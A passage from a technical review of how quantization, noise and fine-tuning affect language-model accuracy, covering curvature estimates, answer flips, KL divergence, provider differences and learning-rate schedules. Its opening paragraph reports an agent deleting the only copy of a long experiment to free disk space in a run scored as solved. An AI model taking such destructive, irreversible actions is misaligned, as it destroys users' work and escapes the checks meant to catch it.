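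A single project can contain both kinds of work. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, 75% of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark counted as solved, the agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space. The task's final check could not detect the loss, and rerunning the agent would not restore the data. A developer could reduce this risk with backups and restricted permissions, without making every output more accurate, but a score based only on finished tasks gives them little reason to do so.

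The value of accuracy also depends on human supervision. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. A programmer who approves each change provides that review, but the programmer's time is expensive. Selling agents to work without supervision therefore increases the value of both accuracy and automatic checks.

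Measuring accuracy and cost together may create the strongest incentive for systems that depend on accurate outputs. Suppose an error ruins a job worth $100, and a check on each step costs $0.20 and catches 90% of errors. If 1% of steps are wrong, the check saves an average of $0.90 per step, so it is worth keeping. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong, the check saves just $0.09, and a developer trying to lower costs would remove it. The new system would make fewer mistakes, but nothing would catch them. It would also be more exposed to anything that later made the model less accurate, including the output changes that quantization can cause. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an observed trend, and it reverses for sufficiently valuable jobs. If each error lost $1,000, the same check would again save $0.90 per step.

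## How robust are learned parameters, and do benchmark scores show it?

An agent that works without a checker relies on its model staying as accurate as it was after training. But companies often change a model's parameters before deploying it, for example by storing them with fewer bits or training them further for a new task. Parameter robustness is how little a model's performance falls when its parameters change slightly. It depends on how the parameters change and which kind of performance a researcher measures, so it isn't a single number.

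### Ways to change the parameters

Developers usually release a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces each one with the nearest value from a much smaller set. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these are 0.1 apart, for example, a parameter of 0.437 becomes 0.4. A model with 32 billion parameters then needs roughly 16 gigabytes of memory instead of 64. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* that quantization also speeds up text generation, because loading parameters from memory is the main bottleneck.

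A researcher can also add a small random number to every parameter. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this as a general test that isn't tied to one way of modifying a model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), which tests models under this kind of noise with analog chips in mind, warns that if one noisy model does worse than another, part of the gap may have existed before the noise was added. A fair test therefore compares each model with its own noise-free version.

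Fine-tuning also changes the parameters. Watts and colleagues measure the damage by how much the loss on general text rises. They compare models that have learned the new task equally well, because a model that has hardly changed will have forgotten little but also learned little.

Random changes to a model's parameters can even make it better at some tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Copies of the smallest models mostly got worse at reasoning tasks, but many copies of the larger models scored higher than the originals. The improvements were specialised, so a copy that got better at maths might get worse at chemistry. Part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers, not better reasoning. A robustness test that uses a single benchmark could therefore miss damage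 to other abilities, or even record an improvement.

Robustness to unusual inputs is a separate property, because the request changes while the parameters stay fixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy when researchers altered words in its prompts or added extra context. We can't infer from that result how rounding the model's parameters would affect it.

### Curvature and the rise in loss

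For small changes, calculus gives an estimate of the damage. If θ stands for all the parameters and Δ for the change to them, the new loss is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the loss, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves in every direction. After long training the slope is close to zero, because training has already moved the parameters downhill about as far as it can. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that the slope term also averages to zero if an algorithm rounds up or down at random, without bias.

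That leaves the curvature term. Dividing ΔᵀHΔ by the squared size of the change, ‖Δ‖², gives κ, the curvature in the direction of the change. The estimate is then

rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Suppose the squared size of the change is 0.02. If the curvature is 10, the loss rises by ½ × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1. If the curvature is 30, it rises by 0.3. A rise of 0.1 lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 10% on average (using a geometric mean), and a rise of 0.3 lowers it by about 26%.

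The rise in loss depends on the square of the size of the parameter change. Storing parameters with one bit fewer roughly doubles the gap between allowed values, which doubles the typical rounding error and quadruples its square. A rise of 0.1 would become 0.4 if the curvature in that direction stayed the same.

Researchers use "sharpness" for several kinds of curvature. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes curvature in the steepest direction from curvature in the direction of a particular update. It compares the loss landscape to a river valley, which has steep sides but is almost flat along the river. The distinction matters because random noise spreads over all directions. If one direction in 1,000 had a curvature of 30 and the rest had none, a random change of squared size 0.02 would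 raise the loss by only 0.0003 on average. A change of the same size in the steep direction would raise it by 0.3.

The usual ways to measure sharpness in a model's steepest direction can take hundreds of rounds of calculation and often don't work with the software that makes large-scale training efficient. Most studies have therefore used models with only about 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues look for the smallest learning rate that makes the loss rise on the next training step, which takes five or six runs of the model. This let them track sharpness in a model with 7 billion parameters. However, their method measures curvature in the direction of training, and rounding may move the parameters in a different direction.

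*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that sharpness also depends on how a model's parameters are written. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But adding 0.01 to b changes the output ten times as much in the second version, so that version looks sharper. Quantization wouldn't necessarily hurt it more, because b is ten times smaller and many methods round small parameters more finely. Comparing the sharpness of two differently built models can therefore be misleading.

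### Where the approximation fails

Hu and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They rounded it to 4 bits and compared the actual rise in loss with their estimate from slope and curvature. They repeated the comparison for changes that went only part of the way to the rounded values. The last column below is a further calculation from their figures, using their slope but with the curvature term set to match the actual rise at 10% of the change.

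| Share of the full change | Actual rise in loss (thousandths) | Estimate by Hu and colleagues | Estimate with fitted curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 0.273 | 0.044 | 0.272 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.089 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.83 | 92 |

For the full change, the loss rose by 0.10, about 120 times the estimate. Hu and colleagues conclude that rounding moves the parameters too far for the formula to work, but their own figures suggest that the main problem is their estimate of the curvature. They calculated it from slopes, a common shortcut, and got a tiny negative number even though the loss clearly curved upwards. With the fitted curvature, the same formula predicts the full rise to within about 8%. The formula may be sound for this model, but it's of little use to an engineer who can't measure the curvature well.

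The effects of rounding different layers were also not quite additive. The loss increases from rounding each of the 16 layers separately sum to 0.093, while rounding them all together raised the loss by 0.100.

For fine-tuning, the error tends to go in the opposite direction. Watts and colleagues calculated the curvature along the actual update for models with 60 million parameters and found that the formula usually overestimated the rise in loss. It was accurate at low learning rates and got worse as the rate increased, presumably because the parameters moved further.

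Some failures are too abrupt for any smooth curve to capture. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tests in which 8-bit storage caused almost no loss. But using a 4-bit format in the attention layers of the 8-billion-parameter model produced invalid numbers instead of token scores. Outside contributors traced this to a function in the network that amplified rounding errors by squaring some of its inputs. Engineers would have to test the format itself to find such a problem.

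### Why rounding usually does little harm

Quantizing a large model introduces billions of rounding errors, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) examines why these errors don't ruin the output.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks of layers. The model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each block adds an update to it. At the end, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the hidden state with a stored list of numbers for that token. They rounded the parameters in the blocks to a 4-bit format called NVFP4, without any tuning to limit the damage. They then gave the original and rounded models the same text and tracked the difference between their hidden states.

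Training must do something to limit the errors caused by rounding. In an untrained version of the model, whose parameters were still random, the rounded parameters were just as close to the originals, but the error in the final hidden state was 5.5 times as large. The closeness of the rounded parameters therefore can't by itself explain the trained model's smaller error.

Suppose a block inherits an error e and adds an error u. The squared size of the combined error is

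‖e + u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖u‖² + 2e·u

The last term depends on the directions of the two errors. If e has size 3 and u has size 2, the combined error has size 3.6 when they are at right angles, and 2.6 when they are at 120 degrees and partly cancel.

In the trained model, the errors each block added tended to oppose those from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 blocks, this cancelled 50.2% of the squared error that the blocks added, while the effect was close to zero in the untrained model. Nearly all of the cancellation came from how each block responded to an altered hidden state rather than from the rounding of its own parameters, so a trained block partly corrects errors made before it.

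Chen and colleagues tested whether this cancellation matters by intervening in blocks 17 to 48. They kept the size of each new error but turned it at right angles to the inherited one, which removed the cancellation. The relative error in the final hidden state became 2.94 times as large. When they reversed the new errors so that they added to the inherited ones, the relative error became 8.41 times as large. This is good causal evidence that cancellation limits the damage. The pattern also appeared in OLMo and Gemma models and with other quantization methods, though it's still unclear how training produces it.

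The final hidden state still contains an error, mostly a change of direction. It turns by about 12.5 degrees on average, but its angle to any one token's stored vector changes by only about 0.16 degrees, because the hidden state has thousands of dimensions and most of the turn is in directions that have little to do with any particular token. The highest-ranked tokens are the most stable. Their vectors already point more nearly the same way as the hidden state, so a small turn changes their scores by a smaller proportion.

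These averages leave out about 0.28% of positions in the text, where the errors were extreme. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply would contain about three such positions. Chen and colleagues examined the excluded positions separately and found that some but not all caused failures in the output. The study covered only single next-token predictions, so it doesn't show how errors develop when a model writes a long answer and builds on its own earlier words.

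### What a stable score can hide

Rounding lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.43 percentage points. Most of the drop came from WinoGrande, where accuracy fell by 2.37 points, while accuracy rose slightly on two of the other benchmarks. The original and rounded models' predictions on ordinary text differed much more often than their similar scores would suggest.

| Text | Positions where the top token changed | KL divergence | Rise in loss |
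|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 10.7% | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| WikiText (encyclopedia articles) | 12.7% | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 8.3% | 0.079 | 0.040 |

Many of these changes are probably harmless. If a model gives "big" a probability of 31% and "large" 30%, a tiny change can reverse their order without affecting the meaning. But a different word can also change the rest of an answer. If the top token differs 10% of the time, two models that always chose their top token would write the same text for only about ten tokens on average.

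Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied the same problem in models' answers. They defined a "flip" as an answer that changes from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. In tests of six quantization methods on seven tasks, accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Gains and losses nearly balance, though a random change would be expected to make a good model worse, because wrong answers change more often than correct ones. The margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable answers, tends to be wide when the model is right and narrow when it is wrong. With one 4-bit method, 6.1% of Llama 2 13B's correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 14.4% of its wrong ones.

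Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 four-choice questions right. If 6% of its right answers change, it loses 30. If 14% of its wrong answers change, 70 answers change and about 23 of them become right by chance. Accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, although 5.3% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, the gains and losses were often closer to equal, because a wrong answer that changes is somewhat more likely to become the right one than either of the other wrong ones.

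Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips scored significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded. This suggests written answers can get worse in ways that multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show. The models were from the Llama 2 and Yi families, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a more recent example, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) rounded Teuken-7B's parameters to 4 bits in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. The model's accuracy on 1,838 questions about everyday physics fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of its answers flipped, with about 46 becoming wrong and 43 becoming right. The original and rounded models' probabilities for the next token after the question also differed by 56% of the total. This difference is less alarming than it sounds because it covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that have nothing to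 do with choosing an answer.

### How far has the copy moved?

Engineers often report how far a compressed model is from the original using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original's probability for a token and q is the copy's, then

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

with the sum taken over all tokens. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Total variation is a simpler alternative:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

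This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. Neither number directly measures whether the top token has changed, as these invented examples with three possible tokens show.

| Original | Copy | KL | TV | Top token changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.023 | 0.10 | No |
| 45%, 40%, 15% | 40%, 45%, 15% | 0.006 | 0.05 | Yes |

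KL can also be very sensitive to unlikely tokens. If the original gives a token a probability of 1% and the copy gives it one in a billion, that token alone adds 0.16 to the KL, although only 1% of the probability has moved.

Over many positions, total variation is a good guide to how many top tokens change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, with 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. Total variation was a less reliable guide on code, where the ratio fell below 1 for two of the models she tested later.

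KL is harder to interpret because it grows with the square of a small change, while the margin between the top two tokens shifts in direct proportion to the change. The share of top tokens that change therefore follows the square root of KL, multiplied by a factor that varied fourfold between models and kinds of text. For Qwen3-32B, KL was higher on maths problems than on web pages, but fewer top tokens changed. Felicio found that a few tokens account for much of the divergence on maths problems, which raises the average KL without changing many choices.

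The software that computes KL can also introduce errors. KL can never be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, sometimes returns negative values. The function was least reliable for the copies closest to the original. In one test with 16-bit numbers, it gave a negative average for 24 of a model's 28 layers. Engineers who use KL to decide which layers need more bits could therefore give them to the wrong layers.

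### Does a greater distance mean worse answers?

A quantized copy of a model can differ from the original and still perform equally well. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, using benchmarks of coding, maths, instruction following and other skills.

Across all the copies, a higher KL went with a lower average score. The rank correlation was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would mean that KL and score ranked the copies in exactly opposite orders. Among the copies closest to the original, it was 0.00 for 17 Qwen copies and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for 16 Devstral copies. KL was useful for identifying badly damaged models, but not for ranking the good ones that a user would normally choose between.

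The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let V be the number of questions that only one of the two models gets right, f the share of those that the copy gets right, and N the total number of questions. Then

copy's score = original's score + V(2f − 1) / N

Suppose the original model scores 80% on 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them exactly one of the original and the copy is right. If the copy is right on 50 of those 100, it also scores 80%. If it is right on 45, it scores 79%, and if it is right on 60, it scores 82%. Among the Qwen copies closest to the original, KL correlated strongly with V (0.94) but only weakly with f (−0.14).

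KL also didn't help choose between models on individual questions. When exactly one of two copies solved a coding problem, it was the copy with the lower KL only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. This may be because many different programs can solve the same problem, so a copy can write something quite unlike the original and still be right.

This is a useful correction, but it doesn't prove that KL has no value among good copies. Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the near-original group where the correlation was no longer significant, so a weak correlation in that group is less surprising. They got similar results when they chose copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score. But any group with such similar scores will tend to show a weak correlation, especially with only 16 to 22 models. Some of the researchers work for ByteShape, whose quantized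 model was one of the two in every coding comparison.

A company that needs a copy to match the original model closely could sensibly measure total variation or the share of changed tokens. If the company only wants correct answers, it needs to test the copy on the kind of tasks the company will use it for.

### The same model from different providers

Customers of open-weight models have another reason to check, because results for the same model can differ considerably between the companies that sell access to it. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 through several providers on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder reports from the resulting chart that the best of 15 providers scored around 80% and the worst below 40%.

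Most of the causes of low scores that Epoch AI identified were faults in the providers' service, not hidden quantization. Some providers rejected requests when they received too many. Others sent back empty or incomplete replies, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, or took longer than ten minutes to respond. The researchers retried each failed request up to three times, then counted it as a wrong answer. A provider that failed to answer half the questions would therefore score about 40%, even with a perfect copy of a model that normally scores 80%.

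Hosting services can also fail to apply a model's settings. When the researchers tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through Amazon Bedrock, the requested level of reasoning never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. The software developer Simon Willison describes a similar fault at Microsoft Azure, where an old version of the serving software ignored the setting and always used medium effort. Microsoft fixed it by updating the software, without changing the model's parameters.

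Quantization could still explain part of the differences. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may use lower-precision copies without disclosing it. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting this exist, but they require a correctly configured copy of the model for comparison and settings that not all providers offer. A customer who sees a low score usually can't tell whether the parameters or the service caused it. Either cause may affect an agent in the same way, since an empty reply also counts as a failed step.

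### Small losses over long runs

Under the constant-error formula, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. If quantization lowered its accuracy to 98.8%, the number of steps it could complete with a 50% chance would fall by 17%, to 57. Its chance of completing 69 steps would fall to 43%.

Gains and losses are also less likely to balance in a very accurate agent. An agent with 99% accuracy makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 steps, so a quantized copy has few to correct. If the copy fixes two of them but gets four other steps wrong, its accuracy falls to 98.8%, even though only 0.6% of the steps have flipped. Very accurate models may flip fewer answers, because Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips on easier tasks, but the flips that remain are more likely to turn right answers into wrong ones.

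Detecting such a small loss takes a large test. In this example, a developer who compared the two models step by step would need about 6,000 steps before the expected loss was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With only the overall scores from two separate tests, the developer would need about 22,000 steps in each. Published results rarely give enough information to judge whether a test was large enough. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reviewed claims about the speed and accuracy of quantized models, and none of its sources reported standard errors. Only one source, for Google's Gemma, measured speed and accuracy on the same copy of the model.

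## Does training for better scores make parameters more fragile?

Some models lose much more accuracy than others when a company rounds or fine-tunes their parameters. Two common ways of getting better scores might explain part of the difference. Developers train small models on very large amounts of data because small models are cheaper to run. They also reduce the learning rate towards the end of training because this lowers the loss. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about which of these practices makes parameters more fragile.

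### A formula for quantization damage

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 30 million to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They trained the models with 16-bit parameters, then rounded the parameters to fewer bits using GPTQ, a popular method that uses sample text to limit how much rounding changes each layer's output.

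Rounding did more damage to models that had trained on more data, and less damage to larger models. The team fitted the formula

rise in loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and P is the number of bits per parameter after rounding. The fitted exponents were about 0.51 for a and 0.34 for b, and g was about 0.59. With these values, doubling the data multiplies the damage by 1.42, doubling the parameters divides it by 1.27, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. Two other rounding methods gave the same pattern with slightly different constants.

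More damage doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, because a model that trains on more data starts from a lower loss. To find out whether the extra data still helps after rounding, Kumar and colleagues added the damage to the Chinchilla formula:

loss after rounding = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + damage

For a model of fixed size, only the last two terms change as the amount of data, D, grows. The fitted values of β and a were both close to ½, so quadrupling D roughly halves the first of these terms and doubles the second. The table shows this with invented starting values.

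| Training tokens | Loss due to limited data | Damage from rounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 400 billion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6.4 trillion | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The original model improves in every row. The rounded copy is best at 800 billion tokens, where the two terms are equal, and more data makes it worse after that. Kumar and colleagues directly observed this kind of worsening in their smallest model.

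This turning point depends heavily on the number of bits used to store each parameter. By the fitted formula, it is about 850 times higher at 8 bits than at 4. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it at 8 bits would take an unreasonable amount of data. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expect the damage to become noticeable at around 5 bits.

Parameters may become more fragile because a model packs more information into them as it trains, so the same rounding error destroys more of that information. Abilities learned late in training may also build on earlier ones, in which case damage to an early ability would harm everything that depends on it.

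*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded copies of the Pythia models, an open family with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). These models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and had trained on up to 206 billion tokens. The damage grew with D to the power of 0.53, almost the same rate as in the other study. The paper forecasts that 4-bit rounding would raise the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.2 if the model had trained on about 17 trillion tokens. It expects low-bit rounding to become a serious problem for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

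The forecast seems too pessimistic for at least one later model. Qwen3-32B trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the formula fitted to Pythia predicts that 4-bit rounding would raise its loss by about 0.46. Chen, Beyer and colleagues measured a rise of only 0.02 to 0.04. They used a newer 4-bit format and the model's design is different, so this isn't a clean test of how damage depends on data. But the gap suggests that constants fitted to one family of models can be badly wrong for another. Kumar and colleagues had warned that their constants were unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

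### Damage from fine-tuning

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with fine-tuning OLMo-1B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters.

Springer and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of the model's pretraining and trained each one to follow instructions. With one dataset, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens ended up about 3% worse at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the base model had kept improving on all the tests as it saw more data. They call this reversal "catastrophic overtraining".

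The result varied with the task and the model. When the team trained OLMo-1B to work with images, more pretraining kept improving its image score but made it worse at questions about everyday physics. A version with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one might show the same problem after more pretraining.

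Checkpoints from a single run also differ in their learning rate, because the developer lowered it throughout the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens. With enough noise, the loss first fell as training data increased, then rose. The more noise they added, the less training data it took for the loss to start rising.

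Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model, as a developer would in practice, prevented only some of the harm. Even with a tuned rate, more pretraining eventually gave worse results on the new task for two of six datasets, and for four of the six it eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting general web text. A lower fine-tuning rate can protect the model's old abilities but may leave it worse at the new task.

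The team also proved that this must happen in a very simple network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. When it learns one more pattern, its expected loss after random noise changes by

−σ² + 2dγ²σ

where σ is the strength of the pattern, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The first term is the benefit of learning the pattern. The second is the extra damage from noise, because there is now one more pattern to disturb.

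Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.2, while learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. The network learns weak patterns last, so training it for long enough makes the noisy network worse. The proof doesn't involve a falling learning rate, so longer training alone could in principle increase fragility. But a language model is far more complicated than the network in the proof, and developers can't use the proof to predict when the harm would begin.

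### Data or the learning rate?

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argued that earlier work had confused the effect of data with that of the learning rate. The two are easy to confuse under a cosine schedule because the rate falls gradually through most of the run, so a later checkpoint has been trained on more data and also has a lower rate. A "warmup-stable-decay" schedule keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only near the end, so the two effects are easier to distinguish.

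The team measured the damage from 3-bit and 4-bit rounding in hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. The longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens.

The clearest result comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering the rate. The damage from rounding rose quickly at the start of training, stayed almost flat for most of the run, then jumped well above any earlier level when the learning rate fell. The formula from *Scaling Laws for Precision* predicts that the damage triples between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, so the effect of more data must depend on the learning rate.

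Damage rose differently in the OLMo 2 models, which had a different learning-rate schedule. It rose slowly while the learning rate followed a cosine curve, then sharply when the developers lowered the rate quickly in a short final stage.

These runs don't show what would have happened if SmolLM3's developers had lowered the learning rate after 1 trillion tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this on a much smaller scale. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and made other versions with the rate lowered after 12, 28, 46, 64 or 82 billion. Rounding to 4 bits damaged all the versions by similar amounts, even though some had trained on several times as much data as others. However, the damage increased slightly while the rate was constant.

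They also repeated part of the 2024 experiment with models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. Under a cosine schedule, damage increased with data, as in the original study. Under the new schedule, it stayed flat for the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly for the smaller one. The new schedule could also reach a lower loss before rounding, so the improvement didn't require a worse base model.

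Kumar and colleagues had checked whether their result depended on the cosine schedule by repeating the experiment on a 30-million-parameter model with a linearly decreasing learning rate. The damage still grew with the amount of training data. But a linear schedule also lowers the rate throughout training, so this check couldn't separate the two explanations.

Fragility depends on more than the learning rate at the end of training. In one comparison by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, a cosine run with a high peak rate had both lower loss and less rounding damage than runs with the other schedule. Later in SmolLM3's training, a stage on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, a stage that taught the model to reason increased it a lot, and fine-tuning reduced it again.

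### How a falling learning rate could increase sharpness

A simple example shows why smaller updates can make a model easier to damage, even though one might expect them to make it more stable.

Suppose the loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes x to

(1 − ηλ)x

If ηλ is 1.5, each step overshoots the lowest point but ends half as far from it as it began. If ηλ is 2.5, each step ends 1.5 times as far away, and training moves out of the valley. Training can settle only where the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore rules out valleys with a curvature above 2,000, while a rate of 0.0001 allows curvatures up to 20,000. The same change to the parameters raises the loss more in a valley with higher curvature.

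In many neural networks, curvature rises during training until it reaches about this limit, which researchers call the "edge of stability". *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) uses this idea to explain why models become easier to damage. The paper notes that nobody has proved that large language models behave this way, because their training uses random batches of data and adjusts the step size for each parameter.

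Measuring curvature directly took too much compute for the larger models, so the team added noise to the parameters of five models with published checkpoints and measured how much their predictions changed. In the two trained with a constant learning rate followed by decay, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, the change in predictions stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell.

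Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 from different pretraining checkpoints, using the same number of steps and the same learning rate for each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, the model's loss of general ability jumped from the point in pretraining where the developers had started to lower the learning rate. Fine-tuning also began to change the model's internal representations more from that point.

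Although a low learning rate at the end of pretraining seems to make a model more fragile, a low rate during fine-tuning seems to help preserve what the model knows. Rofin and colleagues trained four models with about a billion parameters each to follow instructions. Among versions that fitted the new data equally well, those fine-tuned at a higher rate had lost more of their general ability.

This account could explain part of the reversal in OLMo-1B, because its later checkpoints also had lower learning rates. But the evidence from published models is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and most of their experiments used models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested the link more directly in 160-million-parameter models. They chose when to lower the learning rate, and curvature surged each time they did, which makes it hard to attribute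 the increase to something else that changed at the same point in training.

### Training for flatness

If sharpness makes a model fragile, reducing it should help. Watts and colleagues tested this with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after a small harmful change:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

In the main experiments, the size of the allowed change, ρ, was 0.05. At each step, the algorithm first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates what change would reduce the loss from that point and applies that change to the original parameters. Each step takes about twice as much computation as a step of normal training.

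The team trained models with 20 million, 60 million and 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. In the best-known comparison, they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code after pretraining on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning raised the loss on general text by about 0.5 in the model with standard pretraining but by only 0.1 in the model pretrained with SAM, an 80% reduction in forgetting. Both models learned the new task equally well. The reduction in forgetting was smaller on some other datasets.

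Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM helped only by slowing training, which would have the same effect as stopping early. They compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning, and the SAM models still forgot less. The benefit came from lower curvature in the direction of the fine-tuning update, not from a smaller update. Together with the experiments on decay, these results are fairly strong evidence that sharpness is part of the cause.

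The learning rate alone had a similar but simpler effect. With 60-million-parameter models, the team varied the share of training over which the rate fell. Lowering it over the last 20% of training gave the base model the lowest loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the best balance between learning code and keeping old abilities. A developer who chose the schedule by the base model's loss would therefore have picked a worse starting point for this kind of fine-tuning.

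Watts and colleagues also tested SAM on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on 50 billion more tokens with SAM and a second copy on the same amount of data in the standard way, then fine-tuned or quantized both. The table shows how much less general ability the SAM copy lost than the standard copy.

| Change to the model | Reduction in lost ability with SAM |
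|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (maths) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (maths) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | No improvement |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% |

Before these changes, the SAM copy averaged 42.9 on benchmarks and the standard copy averaged 43.2. A team that compared only those scores would have chosen the standard copy, even though it lost more ability than the SAM copy in four of the five tests. This is a small example of how choosing models by benchmark scores can favour fragile parameters. The scores are accurate for the base model, but most people use modified versions of it.

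### Are both to blame?

It is fairly well established that lowering the learning rate makes a model's parameters more fragile. The effect appears in small controlled experiments and in published models with billions of parameters, under both quantization and fine-tuning. It is less clear whether more data has a separate effect.

Some of the newer results suggest that it does. With standard training, Watts and colleagues' small models became easier to damage as they trained on more data, even when the learning rate was constant until the last 10% of training. Their 60-million-parameter models were trained on up to 3,200 tokens per parameter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found little effect of data in experiments where the 160-million-parameter model was trained on at most 625 tokens per parameter, but their 70-million-parameter model became somewhat more fragile with more data. Data may therefore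 matter mainly when a model is very small for the amount of text it trains on.

Another possible explanation for the extra fragility is a longer learning-rate decay. If the learning rate always falls over the last 10% of training, a run with 16 times as much data also has a decay 16 times as long. A researcher could test this by training models on different amounts of data with decays of the same length.

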